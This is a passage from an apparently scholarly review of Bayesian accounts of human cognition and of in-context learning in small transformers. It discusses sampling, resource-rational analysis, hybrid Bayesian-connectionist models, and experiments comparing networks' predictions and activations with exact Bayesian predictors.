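Psychologists have borrowed sampling more often than any other procedure. Someone who cannot calculate a posterior might still be able to draw a few hypotheses from it and act on those. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues, including Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, argued that taking very few samples is often best, because samples take time.

In a simple case of this argument, a person chooses between two options, and the posterior probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person draws some samples and goes with the majority. Each sample takes one unit of time, and acting on the choice takes 20 more.

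| Samples | Choices that are right | Right choices per 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 31.7 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 30.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 28.6 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 6.2 |

A perfect calculation would be right only 75% of the time, and one sample gets two-thirds of the possible gain over guessing. Taking more samples is worthwhile for slow, important decisions, but three samples are better than one only if acting takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

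This justifies answering with a random draw from the posterior, but it assumes that people have some way of making that draw, which may be the difficult part. In 2010, Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro proposed a method for category learning called a particle filter. The learner holds a few candidate ways of grouping the objects seen so far and updates each one as a new object arrives. Candidates that fit badly drop out, and copies of the better ones replace them.

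With a very large number of candidates, the procedure comes close to the exact Bayesian answer. With only a few, the order of the objects matters, because the learner commits to a grouping early and may have dropped the alternative by the time a later object supports it. People's judgements also depend on order, whereas the original Bayesian model of categories gives the same result in any order. The order effects therefore count against the exact Bayesian function and support a particular approximation to it, which a good average fit could not do in the same way.

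Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, respond to Jones and Love's complaint with a mechanism other than sampling, a neural network whose units involve no randomness. The network is trained only on whether events happened, coded as 1 or 0, and is never given a probability. It learns to output an event's frequency because that minimises its squared error. If an event happens on 3 occasions out of 10, for example, the output with the smallest error is 0.3. A second module combines these outputs by Bayes' rule. Disrupting the network's weights makes it neglect base rates, as people often do.

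We now have two proposed mechanisms for roughly the same function, and each would explain a different human error. Either one is enough to answer the criticism that nobody has proposed a mechanism. Choosing between them would require an experiment for which they predict different results, for example one that measures order effects and base-rate neglect in the same people.

### Charging for computation

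The argument about samples rests on a trade-off between the benefit of thinking and the time and effort it takes. In 2015, Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Goodman made this trade-off the basis of resource-rational analysis, in which a researcher lists the procedures a mind could run, scores each by the value of its answers minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes, and predicts that people will use the one with the highest score.

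Lieder and his co-workers have applied resource-rational analysis to anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the first number a person considered. In an invented example, the best estimate is 60, the person starts at 20, and each adjustment closes 30% of the remaining gap. The person loses one point for each unit of error and three for each adjustment. The first four adjustments reduce the error by 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 units, so they are worth making. A fifth would reduce it by only 2.9, so the person stops at 50.4. Someone who started at 100 would stop at 69.6. Both estimates are biased towards their starting numbers, but neither person could do better by continuing. If each adjustment loses six points instead, perhaps because the person is in a hurry, it is best to stop after two, at 40.4.

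So a person who falls short of the Bayesian answer may still be acting rationally. But a researcher who sees an estimate of 50.4 can pick a penalty per adjustment that makes it optimal, just as a researcher who is free to choose the prior can fit an odd answer about a coin. The prediction that hurrying people will increase the bias is more useful, since it holds for any penalty that rises under time pressure. It is better still to estimate the penalty in one condition and use it to predict the results in another.

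Lieder and Griffiths set out the full programme in a 2020 article, which also drew published commentaries. Davis and Marcus, who had already taken part in the dispute over Bayesian models, argued that limits on computation do not fully explain the limits of human thinking. The objection seems right, though limited. A resource-rational model needs a list of available procedures, and if the list leaves out one that would work well with little computation, something else must explain why people don't use it, such as the accidents of evolution.

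### Keeping the model and dropping the optimality

Sean Tauber, Daniel Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers took the opposite course in 2017. They distinguish Bayesian models that set a standard of optimal behaviour from those that only state a psychological theory. In the second kind, the prior is a hypothesis about what people believe. Researchers estimate it from people's answers and compare it with rival hypotheses, without claiming that the beliefs are accurate or the inference optimal. Tauber and his co-authors blame much of the confusion in the field on the failure to separate the two kinds of model.

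Griffiths and Tenenbaum's treatment of the pharaohs describes people's judgments rather than explaining them. They found that people expect reigns of about 30 years, which is not an optimal expectation. Their analysis of waiting times is even more descriptive, because they inferred both the shape of the prior and its parameters from people's answers.

At Marr's computational level, such a model still describes what people compute but no longer explains why, and that explanation was one of the main attractions of the Bayesian approach. The model also doesn't help us identify the steps people use.

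### Networks that start as Bayesian models

Marcel Binz and colleagues proposed meta-learned models of cognition as an alternative to writing down a prior and calculating with it. The researcher trains a network to learn in context and treats how it learns a new task as a model of how people learn. The network's predictions can approximate the Bayesian predictor's even when the exact calculation is impractical or nobody can write down the likelihood. Limiting the network's size is one way to build limited resources into the model.

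Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, first train a transformer with about 30 million weights on artificial tasks drawn from a Bayesian model's prior, a step they call distillation. They then add a second stage, fine-tuning, in which they continue training the network on a smaller dataset of people's actual answers. This second stage does not force the network to stay Bayesian.

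One of their four tests is Tenenbaum's number game. A computer program produces some numbers between 1 and 100, and people say which others it is likely to produce. Most would accept 20 and reject 53 after seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, but do the reverse after seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55. The Bayesian model includes 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 6" and "all numbers from 50 to 60". The other tests involve logical rules about coloured shapes, a classic set of increasingly difficult categories, and instructions in an invented language.

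The table gives the log-likelihood of human answers that the researchers held back from training. The closer it is to zero, the better the prediction.

| Model | Numbers | Logical rules | Categories | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 | not tested |
| Network, distillation only | −31,436 | −77,250 | −5,601 | −466 |
| Network, human answers only | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 | −1,654 |
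| Network, both stages | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 | −344 |

The network with both stages of training predicts people best every time. In the number game, its correlation with the proportion of people who said yes was 0.81, against 0.66 for the Bayesian model. A network fine-tuned on one study of the categories also predicted the participants in another, published six years later, almost as well as a network fine-tuned on that study itself. But the network doesn't reproduce people exactly. Its simulated young adults classified 86.9% of objects correctly, while real ones classified 78.6% correctly. With the invented language, 44.4% of its errors treated each word as standing for one symbol, compared with 24.4% of people's errors.

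Lake and colleagues also look at where the improvement comes from. When the program produced 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. The fine-tuned network's answers were consistent with a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers", much closer to what people said. Across the tests, fine-tuning generally moved the networks towards simpler rules.

To test whether a badly chosen prior explained the original model's worse fit, Lake and colleagues let the prior probability of each of the 5,084 hypotheses vary freely and fitted them to the human answers. The predictions for new sets of numbers got slightly worse, at −31,419. When they also freed the likelihood, so that each hypothesis could assign any probabilities to the 100 numbers, the score improved to −28,737, which is about 80% of the improvement that the fine-tuned network achieved. This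 model still averages over hypotheses by Bayes' rule, so most of the gap doesn't count against Bayesian updating as such. The largest error was in the assumption about how the program picks its numbers. The test doesn't isolate the cause of the remaining 579 points, which could be hypotheses missing from the list or a departure from Bayes' rule.

The fine-tuned network does explain more than the original model in one respect. Its answers show that people favour even numbers where the theory predicted multiples of 6, and a theorist can build that into the next model. But the method for identifying its hypotheses uses only those on the original list, so it would miss any new idea that people bring to the game. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also deny that the two stages describe how children develop.

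The network is no better evidence about the steps people take than the Bayesian model was. It computes a function closer to theirs, but it does so with attention layers that were chosen for other reasons. The same is true of Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments. Lake and colleagues credit Centaur with handling many tasks at once, but they note that its successes are harder to interpret because its original training data are uncontrolled. They also cite critics who think it exploits patterns in each participant's earlier responses instead of engaging with the task. Their own network mostly can't do this, because it sees the correct answers to earlier examples and hardly any human responses. Neither model explains why people prefer simpler rules. Such rules may be more common in the world or take less effort to think about, and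 a fit to people's answers is compatible with both explanations.

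## Transformers trained on known tasks: comparing outputs with the Bayesian predictor

A researcher who trains a small transformer on tasks drawn from a chosen distribution knows the prior. When the calculation is feasible, the researcher can therefore compute the exact Bayesian predictor and compare its predictions with the transformer's on new sequences.

Many of these networks output a single number and are trained with squared error. The best possible output is then the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, so the comparison uses that mean.

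### Single families and mixtures

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) compared transformers' outputs with the Bayesian predictor's for many families of functions, mostly using 12-layer models. In one test, each function was linear with ten coefficients. The first was 3 in half the functions and −3 in the other half, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. The functions' outputs had no noise, so ten examples were enough to determine all the coefficients.

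With fewer examples, the Bayesian predictor averages over the two halves. Suppose that in the first example the first input is 1, the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9, and the output is 3. The probability that the first coefficient is 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, so the predictor estimates it as 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × (−3) = 2.28, a value that the coefficient never takes in the training data.

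The transformer's errors were almost exactly the same size as the Bayesian predictor's at every prompt length. Two predictors can make errors of the same size while giving different answers, so Panwar and colleagues also worked out the coefficients the network was effectively using. They gave it the same examples with 20 different new inputs and solved for the coefficients that would produce its answers. These were nearly identical to the Bayesian estimates.

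Panwar and colleagues conclude that a transformer does not need to recognise the task first and then solve it, because the Bayesian formula does both at once. The outputs show that the network blends the two steps while the evidence is unclear, but they don't show how, since a network could compute both answers separately and then average them.

Another experiment varied the training data to test whether transformers favour low frequencies when the examples fit several functions, as a general preference for simple answers would predict. The functions were sums of waves. When every training function contained all ten frequencies, the network showed no preference. When the functions had different maximum frequencies, low frequencies appeared in more of them than high ones did, and the network favoured low frequencies on short prompts. Training data with more high frequencies produced the opposite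 bias. This is better evidence for a prior than a single good fit, because the same architecture developed opposite biases from different training data.

The exact Bayesian prediction is often impossible to calculate. For some task families, Panwar and colleagues estimated it by random sampling, and for others they could only compare the network with strong conventional methods. Agreement with a strong method shows that the network is good at the task but is weaker evidence that its answers are Bayesian.

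Panwar and colleagues also propose a link to the learned-algorithm account. Transformers with very few layers match gradient descent on linear regression, and Panwar and colleagues suggest, in line with resource-rational analysis, that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such small networks can compute. This remains a hypothesis, because they don't rule out a closer approximation by another procedure of the same size.

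### When the training tasks are limited

In the experiments with ten coefficients and with waves, the network was trained on new functions throughout. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied what happens when training reuses a fixed set of tasks. They drew between a handful and about a million sets of eight regression coefficients from a normal distribution and generated all the training sequences from them. They tested the networks on the training tasks and on new ones from the same distribution.

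There are now two Bayesian predictors to compare the transformer with. The first has a uniform prior over the training tasks. The second has the full normal distribution as its prior and makes the same predictions as ridge regression.

In the one-coefficient example from earlier, the two predictors can give very different answers. Suppose training included only two tasks, with coefficients 0.5 and −1. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the first predictor puts all but about a millionth of its probability on 0.5, so it predicts 1.5 for a new input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 1.333 and predicts 4. More examples from a task with a coefficient of 1.4 would bring the ridge estimate closer to 1.4, but the first predictor's estimate could never go above 0.5.

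Training rewards the first predictor, because it has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks' performance matched it, and they did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks there was a threshold:

- Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the network towards the predictor that knows only those tasks.
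- Above it, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the other predictor would have had a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues describe the networks trained on many tasks as "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". Their title shortens this to "non-Bayesian", which suggests a more general conclusion than the experiment supports. They themselves say that ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor for a normal prior over all tasks.

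They tested whether a modified version of the original Bayesian account could explain the network's behavior. A network that can't store thousands of tasks precisely might behave like a Bayesian predictor with a blurred memory of them. They built such a predictor by replacing each training task in the prior with a normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of training tasks, the network still did better than this predictor.

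When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal one, the transformers trained on enough tasks learned the best predictor for that distribution rather than ridge regression. Their behaviour therefore depended on the distribution behind the training tasks, although they had seen only a finite sample from it.

Panwar and colleagues found the same pattern with families of functions. Ten inputs give 55 products of two inputs, counting squares, and each family used ten of these products, which allows about 29 billion families. Networks trained on a few families did badly on new ones. Networks trained on more, up to 5,000, did about as well on new families as on their training families, but worse on their training families than networks trained on fewer. The exact Bayesian predictor required too much computation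 here, so the researchers compared these networks with another transformer, trained on families drawn from the full range.

Panwar and colleagues also repeated the regression experiment and followed the networks during training. When trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks, a network first matched ridge regression and did equally well on new tasks and training tasks. With further training it got worse on new tasks and ended up between the two predictors. The prior that best fits these networks therefore depends on how long they were trained.

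### A prior over predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reinterpreted these results. They call the two predictors "memorizing" and "generalizing" and point out that both are Bayesian, since they differ only in their priors. They ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and answer by adding a second Bayesian model on top of the first to explain how training selects between the two predictors.

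They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. In their model, a network's prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

The weight p depends on the amount of training N and the number of tasks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty

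The loss advantage is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The complexity penalty reflects how much longer its description is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate description length by compressing each predictor's program together with any data it needs. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, so its penalty grows as tasks are added. The penalty acts as a prior that favours simple predictors, and evidence from training can outweigh it.

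Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, the loss advantage is 0.2 and the penalty is 16. The weight on the memorizing predictor is then 0.002 after 2,500 training steps, 0.5 after 6,400 and 0.98 after 10,000. If more tasks double the penalty, the weight doesn't reach 0.5 until 25,600 steps, four times as long. This accounts for both earlier findings. A network generalizes first and memorizes later, and with enough tasks, training ends before the switch happens.

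The formula has three free parameters: α, γ, and an exponent β in the complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them jointly to 11 training runs that differed in the number of tasks, using many stages of training from each run. They did a separate fit for each of 72 combinations of task type, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. In linear regression, the mean R² between the formula's predictions and the networks' was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect score.

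### What was fitted and what could have failed

Judging by the disputes over human reasoning, whether this is another case of choosing the prior to fit the behaviour depends on what the researchers fixed before they saw the results.

The researchers did not choose either of the two priors to fit the networks' answers. One is the list of training tasks, and the other is the distribution from which they drew that list. The match with ridge regression was not predicted in advance, since Raventós and colleagues had reported it two years earlier. But these priors severely limit what the account allows. It would clearly fail if a network's answers matched neither predictor nor any average of the two.

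| Claim | What was fitted | What would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs are an average of the two predictors' | Nothing | Outputs that no such average matches | It fails early in training, so the researchers leave that stage out |
| The weight follows the formula | Three numbers for each set of 11 runs | Poor predictions for conditions left out of the fit | Close match on the 20% left out |
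| The time needed for memorizing to take over grows faster than the number of tasks | Same three numbers | A proportional or slower increase | It grew faster, but the last two networks switched more slowly than predicted |
| With enough training, the network fully memorizes | Nothing | A weight that levels off below 1 | Several networks levelled off early |

The formula did well on the first three claims, although an R² of 0.97 is weaker evidence here than it appears. With eight coefficients and little noise, ridge regression can recover a task from about eight examples, after which the two predictors nearly agree. By a rough calculation, even if a network only memorized, ridge regression alone would predict its outputs with an R² of about 0.9 on prompts of 32 examples. The formula's weight also had a correlation of 0.99 with a direct measure of which predictor each network was closer to,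 which is more informative than the R².

The 20% of conditions left out of the fit came from the same grid as the other 80%, so neighbouring conditions would have allowed a good guess for many of them without any theory. Predicting when larger numbers of tasks would lead to memorizing was a harder test, because it required training some networks for up to 10 million steps.

The last failure in the table is the clearest. The formula implies that the weight will eventually reach 1 when memorizing has the lower loss, but in several runs it stopped well short. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually reducing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) could bring networks closer to the formula. The effect was fragile, and in one case it disappeared when they lengthened the warm-up at the start of training from 500 steps to 5,000.

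They also made one adjustment after seeing the results. In three classification conditions, the compressed programs were about the same size, so the formula didn't favor memorizing, but networks still memorized small sets of items. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those conditions only. Bowers and Davis criticize this sort of adjustment, but it affects three of the 72 combinations, and the paper reports it openly.

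The three fitted numbers also leave some doubt about how Bayesian the upper level is. A strict Bayesian learner would count every training sequence in full and apply the complexity penalty unchanged. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α, the formula predicted memorizing much too early, and when they removed β, it penalised complexity far too heavily. The version that fits therefore discounts evidence by an amount estimated from the networks. They call the result "approximately Bayesian" given these constraints, which is accurate, but the fit depends heavily on the constraints.

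The weight also stays the same whatever the prompt contains. Someone who was unsure which of the two predictors to trust would use the examples to help decide. For instance, if the network trained on coefficients of 0.5 and −1 starts with equal weight on both predictors, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) should raise the weight on the generalizing predictor from 0.5 to 0.85, because they are 5.8 times as probable under the normal prior as under the two-task prior. The prediction for a new input of 3 would then be 3.63, compared with 2.75 if the weight stayed at 0.5.

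Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and they call extending it to new tasks an important next step. New tasks would also be the best place to look for this difference, because the memorizing predictor does worst on them.

So they answer the charge for the claim about each predictor, where the experiment's design sets the priors, but only partly for the claim about training. Raventós and colleagues' original claim also still holds, since networks trained on many tasks do depart from the Bayesian predictor for their training distribution.

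### Predictions beyond average loss

Feder and Urbanke (2026) warn in *Learning Source Structure* that "Bayesian behavior cannot be inferred from good average loss alone." They trained transformers on token sequences from sources with new parameters for each sequence, worked out what the Bayesian predictor would do in unusual situations, and compared the networks' behavior with it.

The first experiment used coin tosses. One network was trained only on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. Another was trained on coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, for which the Bayesian predictor is Laplace's rule. Both networks were tested on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. By exact calculation, the Bayesian predictor with the two-value prior had a loss 2.290 bits lower than Laplace's rule over 256 tosses. The first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's.

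In a more elaborate source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values. Each half of the pair has eight possible values, and its next value depends only on its current one. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two eight-row tables of probabilities instead of one with 64 rows. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 labels, which destroyed the pattern without any signal to the network. A predictor with no assumptions about pairs would learn the new source from a long enough sequence, but a Bayesian predictor certain about the pairs never would. Feder and Urbanke calculated that the Bayesian predictor's loss would stay 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 tokens, the network's excess loss was 2.309 bits, while the Bayesian predictor's on the same sequences was 2.299.

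This result is impressive because the theory predicted a specific failure and its size. But any learner that can only fit two separate tables would end up with the same excess loss. The final loss therefore shows which sources the network's predictions allow for, and is little evidence about whether the network follows Bayes' rule. Losses earlier in the sequence better distinguish the Bayesian predictor from other learners. After 32 tokens, a two-layer network was 0.209 bits from the Bayesian predictor, and a four-layer network was 0.062 bits from it.

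The other three tests also compared numbers:

- **Changing the source.** After 256 tokens, the researchers replaced the table for one half of the pair, or for both. The extra loss should be twice as large with both, and it was 0.350 bits against a predicted 0.345. They point out that any predictor that treats the two halves separately and alike would show the same doubling.
- **A token seen for the first time.** In some sources, all tokens share a tendency to be followed by certain others, so earlier tokens help to predict what follows a new one. Networks trained on these sources came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Networks trained on sources without this shared tendency correctly guessed almost evenly among the 64 tokens.
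- **Copying.** When a token reappears, it may help to predict whatever followed it last time. The Bayesian predictor gained 0.262 bits from the order of the tokens in one condition, and the networks gained 0.263. In sources where order carries no information, using it increased the loss for both.

Network size mattered most when the pattern was hidden. In one source, the pairing of tokens changed with every sequence, so the network had to discover it each time. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits above that of a predictor that knew the source, compared with 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored pairs. Two-layer networks were 0.143 and 0.134 bits above, slightly worse than the predictor that ignored pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits.

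Feder and Urbanke draw a limited conclusion, since their networks had at most 26 million parameters and their sources were artificial. They say that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior, and they expect the match to break down when the training data don't come from fresh draws of a stable family of sources, a condition that Raventós and colleagues had deliberately changed.

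### Reading a prior out of the predictions

Two Bayesian predictors can give the same average answer but have different posterior distributions, and an experiment that compares only average predictions can't tell them apart. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with two regression coefficients and a single example, which has inputs 1 and 1 and output 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, centred on 0.5 for each coefficient. Under a prior that makes many coefficients likely to be almost exactly zero, the posterior has separate peaks but the same mean. For a new example with inputs 1 and −1, both therefore predict an average output of 0, but the normal prior gives a distribution with one peak at 0, while the other prior gives one with a peak on each side of 0.

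They propose a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which needs nothing from the network except its ability to generate tokens. With a coin, it works like this:

1. Give the network the tosses so far.
2. Draw the next toss at random, using the network's probability of heads.
3. Add the result to the prompt and repeat for a long time.
4. Record the proportion of heads in the whole sequence.
5. Start again from the original prompt and do this many times.

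Suppose a network follows Laplace's rule exactly and has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. It assigns heads a probability of 0.667. If it then generates heads, the probability rises to 0.692, and if it generates tails, the probability falls to 0.615. Early results therefore push later ones in the same direction, and each run settles at a different long-run proportion of heads. By de Finetti's theorem, these proportions follow the posterior distribution for the coin's bias across many runs, or the prior if the runs start from an empty prompt.

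Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with a uniform prior and recovered a nearly uniform distribution from the empty prompt. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered distribution was close to the exact posterior. They then applied the method to urns, linear regression, and sequences in which each token depends on the one before. There, networks still shifted from the memorizing prior to the generalizing one as the number of tasks grew, and with intermediate numbers of tasks they generalized first and memorized later. These results support the earlier studies, whose conclusions might have been artifacts of comparing only average predictions.

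The method depends on the network's generated sequences being exchangeable, or meeting a similar condition when each token depends on the last. A trained network meets these conditions only approximately, and small errors could accumulate over a long sequence. The generated sequences are also finite, so their proportions only approximate the long-run ones.

Aswadi and colleagues say that a match with both the prior and the posterior indicates that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. This is true of the network's predictions taken together, but a device that only counts how many coin flips came up heads would pass the same test. We have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it holds a posterior.

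## Inside trained transformers: evidence about the procedure

Counting heads and correcting an estimate in shrinking steps give the same predictions for a coin, so only looking inside a device could show which one it does. Different procedures compute different intermediate quantities. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), two gradient steps give a coefficient of 0.947 and then 1.333. Dividing the sum of xy by one plus the sum of x² also gives 1.333, but the intermediate quantities are 8 and 6.

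To show that a network follows a procedure, researchers need to find the procedure's intermediate values in its activations and test whether changing them changes the output. Suppose a researcher finds a coefficient of 0.947 in the activations after the first layer and overwrites it with 1.5. If the second layer takes a gradient step from whatever value it receives, it will update the coefficient to 1.559, and the prediction for a new input of 3 will change from 4.00 to 4.68. If the prediction stays at 4.00, the network isn't using that number.

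### Why a readable quantity may be unused

Researchers usually find intermediate quantities with probes. A probe can show that a quantity is computable from a network's activations, but this does not establish that the network computes it. For example, the device that predicts coin tosses by counting never calculates the variance of the Bayesian posterior. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, that variance is 0.017, and a probe could learn to read it from the two counts because they determine it. One of Wu's two imaginary devices is an even clearer case, since it stores the correct probability that the switch is on but does not use it when responding to new digits. A probe would find that probability, but altering it would change none of those responses.

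The probe may also perform the task itself. Davies and Khakzar warn that a flexible enough probe can memorize the link between activations and the target, whatever the network. In their extreme example, engineers attach a language model to an already trained image-recognition network and train the language model to write captions. The language model could be called a probe, but its captions would not show that the image network can write English. A simple probe avoids much of this problem but will miss anything the network encodes in a more complicated way.

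### Which textbook method the outputs resemble

Akyürek and colleagues compared the network's outputs and searched inside it for intermediate quantities. Although their title is about which learning algorithm the network runs, they placed only the search at Marr's algorithmic level and put the output comparison at the computational level.

One study trained transformers on linear functions with eight coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and compared a 16-layer network with several textbook methods. These included one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent taking the examples one at a time, ridge regression and ordinary least squares. When the examples had no noise, least squares matched the network's predictions far more closely than the other methods did, with a squared difference below 0.01 at almost every prompt length.

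This held even for prompts with fewer than eight examples, where many functions fit perfectly. With two coefficients and a single example with inputs 1 and 1 and output 1, any pair that adds up to 1 fits. By convention, least squares uses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.5 and 0.5, and the network did the same. The Bayesian account explains this by a normal prior centred on zero, which makes small coefficients more probable.

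Adding noise allowed a sharper test, because the Bayesian predictor for this task is then ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances and found that the penalty that best matched each network was always the Bayesian one.

On the task without noise, the algorithm that most closely matched a network depended on the network's depth. One gradient step was closest for one-layer networks, though it was not a good match. Ridge regression was closest for networks with two to four layers, and least squares for those with eight or more. Least squares is the Bayesian answer when there is no noise, so the shallower networks were not computing it. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that in-context learning need not produce the prediction with the lowest expected error.

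One hand-designed transformer computes ridge regression exactly by updating a matrix after every example. With eight coefficients, that matrix has 64 entries. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with as few as 16 numbers at each position. That is too few to hold the matrix at one position, so these networks could not have used this method.

Akyürek and colleagues then used probes to look inside a network trained on a task with four coefficients. They looked for two quantities, the sum of each input multiplied by its output (the 8 in the regression example) and the least-squares coefficients. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the order in which a person would calculate them. A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the network does not store the quantities in the straightforward form that the designed transformers use.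 As a control, they trained another network on a task where the coefficients never changed, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the sums much less well from that network.

The control makes it less likely that the probes computed the two quantities themselves, but these quantities can't identify the algorithm. Gradient descent from zero needs the sum for its first step, and ridge regression needs it too. Any successful method reaches the coefficients, because they are the answer. A partial estimate like 0.947 would have been more informative. The researchers also did not alter the quantities they found, and they call this evidence preliminary.

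### Gradient descent or a faster method

Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained networks with their gradient-descent construction. A trained network with a single linear attention layer gave almost the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and its predictions changed in almost the same way when the new input changed. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and came close to a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer, which partly corrects for the curvature of the loss.

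*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, the 2023 paper by Deqing Fu and colleagues, proposes that the layers approximate a version of Newton's method that repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse. Suppose the examples constrain one combination of coefficients ten times as strongly as another. A gradient step that eliminates the error in the strong combination removes only a tenth of the error in the weak one, so 53% of that error remains after six steps. Each round of Newton's method doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so six rounds are equivalent to 64 steps and leave 0.1% of the error.

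In this example, six Newton rounds and 64 gradient steps give identical predictions, so a network's final output can't distinguish the two methods, but the rate of improvement from layer to layer can. Fu and colleagues read a prediction out of each layer and found that each middle layer matched about three rounds of Newton's method. Matching each successive layer with gradient descent took exponentially more steps. This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because any other procedure that improves as quickly would also fit.

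These results from 2022 and 2023 all concern linear regression, and later work has limited what they show about depth. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) describes a finding by Blake Bordelon and colleagues that repeated gradient steps help when the spread of the inputs varies from prompt to prompt. If the spread stays the same, training can build the correction for it into the weights, and one layer of linear attention is enough for a normal prior.

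### Beliefs in the activations

Other researchers have looked for the quantities in the Bayesian account. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on text from small hidden Markov models. Someone who knows the hidden Markov model but can't see its current state can assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every token. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Across all possible texts, these points can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal.

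A linear probe is unlikely to produce such a pattern by itself, so the activations very probably contain these beliefs in a simple form. The beliefs are about the current state of a source that the network saw throughout training, but in-context learning requires beliefs about which of many tasks the prompt comes from.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used tasks that change with every sequence. They call these "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the exact posterior is known and there are far too many possibilities for a network to memorize. In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. The Bayesian predictor spreads its probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared yet. In another task, the network reads a header that gives the probabilities of a five-state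 hidden Markov model, then tracks that model.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's predictions with that of the Bayesian predictor's. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. On the pairing task, where entropy starts at 4.3 bits, the two differed by an average of 0.003 bits. On the hidden Markov models, the average difference was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 tokens, rising to 0.0125 at 30 tokens and 0.029 at 50. Two predictions, such as 90% heads and 10% heads, can have the same entropy and still disagree, so they also compared the full distributions and found them close.

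The smallest of these errors depends heavily on the set-up. In a comparison of different kinds of network, a transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, about 650 times as large.

| Network | Pairing task, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recalling stored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
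| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Mamba, an architecture without attention, carries a running summary from token to token, and the current token controls how the summary changes. It did better than the transformer on the hidden Markov models, and its last-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. So two networks that work in very different ways can approximate the same Bayesian predictor, as Marr's separation of levels describes.

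To find out how the transformer does it, Agarwal and colleagues removed parts and studied the geometry of the activations. Removing any one layer made the error on the pairing task more than ten times larger, and one attention head (a unit that performs attention with its own queries, keys and values) in the first layer mattered far more than any other. They describe three stages:

1. The first layer gives each input its own direction by making the keys nearly perpendicular to each other.
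2. In the middle layers, queries line up more and more closely with the keys of the possibilities that remain.
3. In the late layers, the activations spread out along a curve on which position corresponds to the entropy of the posterior.

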